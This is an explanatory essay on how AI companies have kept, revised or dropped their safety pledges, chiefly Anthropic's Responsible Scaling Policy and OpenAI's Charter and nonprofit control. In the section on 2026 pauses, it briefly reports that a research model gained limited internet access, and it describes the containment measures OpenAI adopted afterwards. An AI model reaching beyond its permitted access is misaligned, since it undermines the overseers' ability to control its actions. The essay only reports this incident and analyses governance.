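Nobody knows how long this period will last. As with the ruler and the merchants, this uncertainty makes promises less likely to collapse early, but enforcers who wait for proof of decisive capability may act too late. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress during METR's eleven-week investigation as it would have made in about five months at its earlier pace.

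## Have AI companies kept safety pledges that they can rewrite themselves?

AI developers have made many safety promises at a time when investors, governments and staff can still refuse to help them. Usually the developer writes the promise, decides what it means and can change it. In the best-documented cases, companies have usually changed promises that became inconvenient rather than breaking them outright.

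### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and created no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

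Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside whether companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own wording. The promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for example, became three questions about cybersecurity, insider threats and staff access. They searched documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a company a point on a question if its documents were enough to show that it had done what it promised.

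The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero in that area.

The study is stronger evidence that outsiders couldn't check whether companies kept their commitments than that companies kept or broke them. Seventeen months after the first companies signed, their published documents left almost half of the questions unanswered. A company could score low without breaking a commitment, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the companies also hardly develop models. Companies got points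 for work they might have done anyway, so a high score doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did.

The White House had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. But a new administration took over in January 2025 and rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. The voluntary commitments stayed in place, although the officials who had obtained them had left office.

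### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its best-known pledge after thousands of its employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

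In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles still mention human oversight and international law, but they don't rule out weapons.

The pledge lasted almost seven years and seems to have cost Google some business, so it had some effect. But employees were its main enforcers, and Google could fire them. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, which may have made others less willing to fight for the pledge.

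### Anthropic's promise to pause

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on what it will do as its models reach dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

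The policy used if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

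One of Anthropic's two ways out of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was to amend it. Amendments needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, but nobody outside the company could veto them. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces part of the 2024 version, which added that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would propose any changes.

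Anthropic could also escape its promise through a clause about competitors. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help to prevent. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it. The company could now lower its safeguards if Anthropic itself judged that a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to press the US government to act.

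### Small breaches and frequent revisions

In the policy's first year, Anthropic broke it in small ways. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right for the three-day delay. It then changed the interval between tests from three months to six.

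Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. The table lists the main changes, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | What it added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; broader competitor clause | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | No more promise to design tests for the next level in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
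| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing significant |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause | Regular reports on risk; a public list of safety goals |
| April 2026 | Nothing significant | The trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Full reports go to at least 200 staff, not all with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

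The May 2025 revision relaxed a standard that Anthropic would soon have to meet, since the company announced eight days later that it was activating its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from users.

### What changed in February 2026

The revision of 24 February 2026, version 3.0, was much larger. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, for example, moved to the second category. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with a high standard and could lower it if rivals didn't match it, whereas it now starts with a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

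The company left its existing safeguards in place. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including for models it uses only internally, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals it would grade itself on.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. On the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

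### Was Anthropic ever tied to the mast?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, uses the image of Ulysses to argue that the policy never bound the company to the mast. Anthropic could always revise it, he says, and had always warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. He accepts that it was easy to get the opposite impression and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

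Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He writes that a voluntary pause was never one of their main goals. He wanted companies to build safeguards sooner, try out practices that governments could later require, and help people agree about the risks. He claims some success with the safeguards. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required teams across the company to cooperate, and he doubts it would have managed this without the policy.

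Karnofsky thinks the higher thresholds worked less well. Anthropic's leaders thought a model might cross them within two years, and the company would then have needed protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to provide it in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, so declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging to the company. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

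Events that month suggest why he was worried. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one.

This is a good argument against letting a company judge its own models when the answer could force it to stop, but a weaker one for removing that consequence. The obvious remedy, as with governments that want to spend more in an emergency, is to have a reliable outsider decide. Anthropic said in its policy that no well-established organisations existed to review its risk assessments, so this remedy may not have been available in February, but METR investigated the company later that year.

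Karnofsky also thinks that a pause by one company could do harm. Some rivals would treat it as an opportunity, and it might not alarm the public, because there may be a long period when a developer can't show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in those conditions might appear to be raising a false alarm.

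Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed Karnofsky's account of what Anthropic had promised. He said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some had contrasted it with vaguer assurances that Anthropic wouldn't push AI capabilities forward, and had told him to hold the company to the policy. They hadn't said that the promise depended on other companies doing the same. Habryka argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if its leaders can change the policy whenever they think a pause is unwise, and that Anthropic should have presented the policy as a statement of its current intentions.

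Critics also quoted an earlier paper by Karnofsky on if-then commitments, which describes developers delaying their work "if needed" until safeguards are ready. But the paper also recommends escape clauses for cases where a less careful rival is close behind, so Karnofsky is right that his own writing allowed for exits. This doesn't answer Habryka's complaint about what other employees said, and Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic gave the wrong impression partly supports that complaint.

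They also disagree about how people should react when a company revises a pledge. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. That approach is hard to defend because outsiders usually know less than the company. If a company may drop a pledge whenever it has a plausible reason, the pledge does little to constrain its later decisions. Reputation can enforce a pledge only if the company expects to lose some trust for changing it, even when it has an argument for doing so. The drawback is that people will sometimes punish a sensible revision.

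Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and followed through, in which case it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down how much risk it was adding. The third option was to drop the promise openly, which they think was best. They already doubted that the company would pause, so they thought it had given up less than its critics believed.

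They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might cite its example when weakening their own policies. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They also said that a company that blames a collective problem should push hard for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did call for binding law later that year, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

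### What the policy still requires

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still in force on 2 December. It requires Anthropic to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, and to publish Risk Reports on schedule. Anthropic published one in August 2026. If the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. About once a year, an outside firm must check whether the company followed its own procedures.

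Anthropic has met some of the goals in the Roadmap, although they are not "hard commitments". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 Anthropic finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's view that companies work well towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. It is weaker evidence about goals that would be very expensive, since Anthropic chose this one partly because it expected to succeed.

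Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it leaves out important information and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. METR reviewed part of the August report and had access to a private version. Anthropic could redact confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its conclusions. Such disclosures can embarrass the company, but a reviewer can't stop it from training a model.

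Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise to delay. It sets out three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
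| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic decides whether any of these situations exists, and it admits that it will often have too little information to be sure. It has not promised to wait if its rivals are close behind and careless.

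The promise about having a lead would matter most if Anthropic ever gained decisive capability, but outsiders would then be least able to enforce it. The company's own board could delete the appendix beforehand. Until then, the public can at least judge the company against the promise.

### When the threshold arrived

On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for the acceleration of AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it didn't think met the threshold.

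The old policy had a similar threshold but applied it to individual models, so Anthropic might have argued in November that it didn't yet have to pause. But it would have faced that question soon, and Karnofsky had wanted to change the policy well before then. He thought dropping a promise at the last moment would encourage other companies to do the same.

The appendix probably didn't require a delay either. Anthropic's best public model was about level with OpenAI's, so Anthropic had little reason to believe that no competitor would soon catch up.

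Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January. Anthropic had already used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

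Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. He had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, in which case the waits would add only 84 days. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and has suggested that it may get longer.

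In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

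These pauses count against the view that no leading company will ever slow down while its rivals continue. Karnofsky had doubted that any would slow down significantly because of a safety policy. But the companies chose when to stop and restart, and the pauses lasted weeks, so they are poor evidence of what either company would do if making a model safe took two years.

### Breaking a pledge and revising it

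The law can make it expensive for a company to break a pledge, but it rarely prevents the company from changing one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can still change its framework without anyone's permission, though if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

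A company therefore breaks the law if it abandons a safeguard before updating its framework, but not if it updates the framework first. This resembles the two-step escape from a poorly entrenched law. The framework must still cover certain subjects, including how the company assesses catastrophic risks and secures its model weights, but the company largely chooses how strict to be.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its duties under laws like California's, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaking the voluntary policy may therefore not breach the framework that California enforces. The fines are also small relative to Anthropic's revenue. By Parekh's figures, the company takes in $1 million in less than ten minutes.

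New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach to departures and amendments. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that deceives its customers. It generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. This would be easier to show for a false claim about how a chatbot handles private data than for a broken promise to pause training. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that turns a pledge into a duty the company can't rewrite alone.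 It can then seek heavy penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

The Federal Trade Commission has occasionally acted against companies that revised their promises. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of promising not to share customers' data, then changing its privacy policy and renting out data collected under the old one. Those customers had already handed over their data in reliance on the promise. A revised safety policy that changes only what a developer will do in future is harder to challenge this way. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, but a subpoena is a demand for information and doesn't show that either company broke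 the law.

The table compares what a developer such as Anthropic faces in each case.

| | Breaking a pledge still in force | Revising it first |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Staff can report it, and the board must hear of serious cases | The board has to approve |
| California | Up to $1 million per violation, if the pledge is in the legal framework | Publish the change and the reasons |
| Federal Trade Commission | Possible action if it misled customers | Little risk, unless customers had already relied on the old terms |
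| Public reaction | A clear breach that critics can point to | An argument about whether the change was justified |

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's large revision made some people lose trust in its commitments, and that will make its later promises, such as the 14-day wait, less convincing. But investors don't seem to have minded much. In November 2026 the company went public in what The Straits Times called a record-breaking debut, and its shares rose about 8% early on the day Amodei announced the delay.

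Employees may have lost more. Some critics said people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause, though Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. Anyone who joined Anthropic for that reason could still resign, but couldn't take back the work they had already done.

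## What became of OpenAI's Charter and non-profit control?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by rewriting a policy. OpenAI made some of its early promises harder to drop by building them into its legal structure and contracts. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, so it had no shareholders whose profits could come first. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

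In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter of principles, and in 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money. By then it had accepted four limits that would matter most if it came close to building AGI.

| Limit | Who could enforce it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and help it | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI |
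| Cap investors' profits and give the rest to the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | The board, with investors' agreement |
| Keep the company under the nonprofit's control | The nonprofit's board | The board |
| Withhold AGI from Microsoft, the main investor | OpenAI, under its contract | OpenAI and Microsoft together |

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could also step in if the nonprofit betrayed its mission. But they didn't run the company, so day-to-day enforcement of the limits depended on the board.

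### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so, and investors had no vote. Under rules OpenAI described in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

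Altman returned within five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale, which the dismissal had put at risk. Some investors considered suing. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman then left the board.

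No court had ruled against the directors, and they could have refused to give in. But they would have controlled a company with almost no staff, while its former researchers did similar work at Microsoft without the nonprofit's oversight. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission, but that position is harder to defend because the work would have continued after the collapse.

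When OpenAI's board tried to restrain its chief executive, Sam Altman, the staff took his side, whereas Ulysses's crew kept him tied to the mast. Staff enforce what they want, which may not be what the company once promised.

The crisis is weaker evidence of how staff would react in a dispute over safety. The directors gave almost no public explanation, so employees had little reason to risk their jobs and shares by supporting the board. More might have done so if the directors had pointed to a dangerous model. A law firm later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

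The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit corporation at least since that November. This probably goes too far, because the nonprofit kept its legal powers, which later gave the two attorneys general grounds to intervene.

### Why OpenAI wanted a new structure

When it created the for-profit company, OpenAI expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By December 2024, major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI (2024) said investors were willing to provide more money but wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also objected that its structure didn't let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

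OpenAI therefore planned to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This company would run the business. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and spend its money on charitable work in areas such as health care and education, but would no longer control the company.

Nonprofit control was supposed to protect the mission from investors, but OpenAI proposed to end it because investors disliked it. This is close to the time inconsistency Strotz described. OpenAI did need money, though, and it had argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI turned out. It could also fairly reply that it hadn't foreseen in 2019 how much money it would need.

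By then OpenAI had also made a conflicting promise to investors. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that investors in two funding rounds could reclaim about $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI didn't remove the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. No creditor had a similar claim if OpenAI broke its promise to humanity, which the nonprofit's control was meant to protect.

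Some critics think strong nonprofit control was a mistake. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that self-appointed guardians who can override investors may harm both the investors and the mission. They find only one earlier example, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership, where they think the guardians harmed both. A single case from another industry is weak evidence about AI, but in 2023 OpenAI's directors came close to driving its staff to a company with no such mission.

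### The cap on profits

In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the other investors' caps separately and hasn't disclosed the details.

OpenAI abolished its profit caps in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company's ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion. News reports in 2023 had put its previous stake at about 2%, plus everything above the caps. The table shows what the nonprofit would receive under each arrangement if the caps added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure.

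| Total paid to all owners | Old arrangement: 2%, plus everything above the caps | New arrangement: 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0.01 trillion | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0.02 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.30 trillion |

The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement below about $1.3 trillion and worse above it, though the cap existed because of fortunes on that larger scale. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This would narrow the gap, but OpenAI hasn't published the full terms. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares.

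In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman said the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many good AGI companies. He may be right that competition will keep profits down, but then the cap would rarely have cost investors anything, so it's odd that they wanted it removed. Some may just have preferred simpler shares, while others presumably thought OpenAI might still make enormous profits.

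The nonprofit has become rich. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI equity and share rights worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year. Its wealth now depends on the share price of the company it oversees.

### Keeping AGI from Microsoft

OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of AGI. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit could decide not to sell it.

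The programmer Willison (2026) traces this term's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2023, the companies reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This profit threshold made the term easier to apply but had little to do with whether a system was safe to sell.

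In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would check any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Outside review is usually an improvement, as it is when governments claim an emergency, but the nonprofit could no longer keep AGI off the market. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from advocacy groups, points out that Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI. The panel's decision would still have affected payments and some of Microsoft's other rights.

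In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers that the AGI term no longer has any effect, and it's hard to read the announcement any other way.

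The two parties changed the contract rather than breaking it, because each wanted something else more. They didn't have to pay a third party to agree, as the seller would in Schelling's house sale. The public had the most to lose from the change, but it couldn't object because it wasn't a party to the contract.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The plan to end nonprofit control faced a stronger obstacle in the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California both questioned the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit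 would stay in control.

The two state attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI was in a hurry. Half of a planned $40 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank depended on the restructuring, and a lawsuit by either state could have delayed it. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a set of requirements, 20 by Not For Private Gain's count. The main ones appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

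| What OpenAI agreed to | Weak point |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Shareholders can remove some of them too |
| On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission | They can weigh profits in other decisions, such as lobbying |
| A nonprofit committee can halt the release of a model | The public documents don't fully define its powers |
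| California gets 21 days' notice of certain changes | Notice isn't a veto |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | The company writes the report |

The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints directors through a special class of shares, Class N. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep this power even if it sold its 26% stake. Other shareholders can remove a director with two-thirds of the vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, removing a director the Foundation supported would require about 90% of the other shares. Removal would be easier if the Foundation sold its stake, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

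The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. This goes further than most safety frameworks, which let a company release a model once the model meets the company's own standard. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same information as its directors.

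The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the rights of its special shares. It must also give notice before moving its own headquarters or the company's out of the state. Bonta can hire experts to study a proposed change at OpenAI's expense. He can't forbid the change himself, but he can ask a court to block it, and three weeks may be enough time to do so.

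OpenAI can't cancel its agreement with California without the state's written consent, so the agreement is much stronger than a policy OpenAI could edit by itself. But the agreement lets the nonprofit's board give up its special shares, which carry most of its power over the company. The attorneys general are also elected, and their successors may care less about OpenAI or may want its jobs and taxes more. California's agreement includes lengthy praise of the company for providing both.

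### Nine directors on both boards

The nonprofit Foundation is supposed to oversee the company, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the agreement. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who is not on the company's board.

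OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to keep the mission and the business together and avoid "fragmented governance". A board of outsiders might know too little about the company to oversee it well, and in 2023 a board at odds with management nearly destroyed it. But if the nine directors who sit on both boards approve a risky plan for the company, the Foundation can't provide much independent review. The attorneys general required yearly training to remind these directors that they owe their duty to the mission.

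The overlap matters especially for the safety committee, whose power of approval OpenAI agreed to secure through a contract between the nonprofit and the company. Nine people sit on both sides of that contract, so they could probably rewrite it if they agreed among themselves. Here the regress of enforcers ends with Bonta, a state official whom OpenAI can't dismiss. They would have to send him any material amendment promptly and warn him in advance of material changes to the committee's authority.

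Not For Private Gain also warned that the warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, could reward the nonprofit for moving fast when waiting would be safer for the public.

### A published promise and a binding one

In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the final stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

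This promise is demanding because it would apply when OpenAI had most to gain from breaking it. It's also vague, and OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was close to AGI and shared the right values. A company that badly wanted to win could easily conclude that its rival failed either test.

The attorneys general could have made OpenAI write the promise into the new company's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company and limits what its directors may do. A court can block or undo an act that violates the certificate. Changing it normally takes a vote of both directors and shareholders, and changing the mission statement also takes the nonprofit's written approval. The certificate does contain the mission and the rule that directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety.

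The company's certificate of incorporation doesn't contain the Charter's promise to stop and assist. California's agreement requires the company only to "publish" the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Delaware's summary is somewhat stronger, because it says the company will use those principles. Not For Private Gain welcomed this as an important concession but pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate.

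Suppose that a careful rival came within a year of AGI and OpenAI kept competing. If the promise to stop competing were in the certificate of incorporation, a judge could decide whether the rival met its description. Under the present arrangement, an attorney general would have to argue that OpenAI's directors had betrayed the broader mission. The directors could answer that humanity was safer with OpenAI still competing, and quote the Charter's passage about staying at the cutting edge.

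On 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft deal, OpenAI published another set of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. But he doesn't promise to stop competing with anyone or to help a rival finish first.

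Altman also promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. He doesn't mention the Charter in the document, so readers can't tell whether he thinks the new principles replace it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with its promise intact. OpenAI's agreement with California still refers to the Charter, so the April principles didn't formally repeal anything.

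OpenAI has never invoked the promise. Its pauses in 2026 were brief and didn't involve helping a competitor. Anthropic's best public models are now about level with OpenAI's, so a rival might realistically build AGI first. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI a year earlier to disclose how it would carry out the promise.

### Who may sue, and when

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, more than a quarter of the cash it says it raised in donations. He left after a dispute over control and later started a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI and others in federal court in California. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business, and of unjustly enriching themselves.

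Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge said she would accept its verdict. Musk's lawyer plans to appeal.

Musk had three years to bring his main claim, so he had to show that the three-year period began no earlier than August 2021. He argued that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and it had created the for-profit company in 2019.

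The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, but OpenAI's lawyer still called the verdict substantive, arguing that it meant Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had to argue that a capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit was already a betrayal, before most of the changes that critics now object to. Once those changes came, OpenAI could say that the real break had happened years earlier. A company that departs from a promise in small steps can therefore be hard to sue at any point.

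Most people couldn't have sued OpenAI to enforce its charitable purpose, because the law generally leaves that to attorneys general. Musk got as far as a trial partly because he had been a donor. California's attorney general can sue without having been a donor, and he has ten years to bring a case over charitable assets. But he also has other work, and he may prefer a settlement to a long fight with a large local employer.

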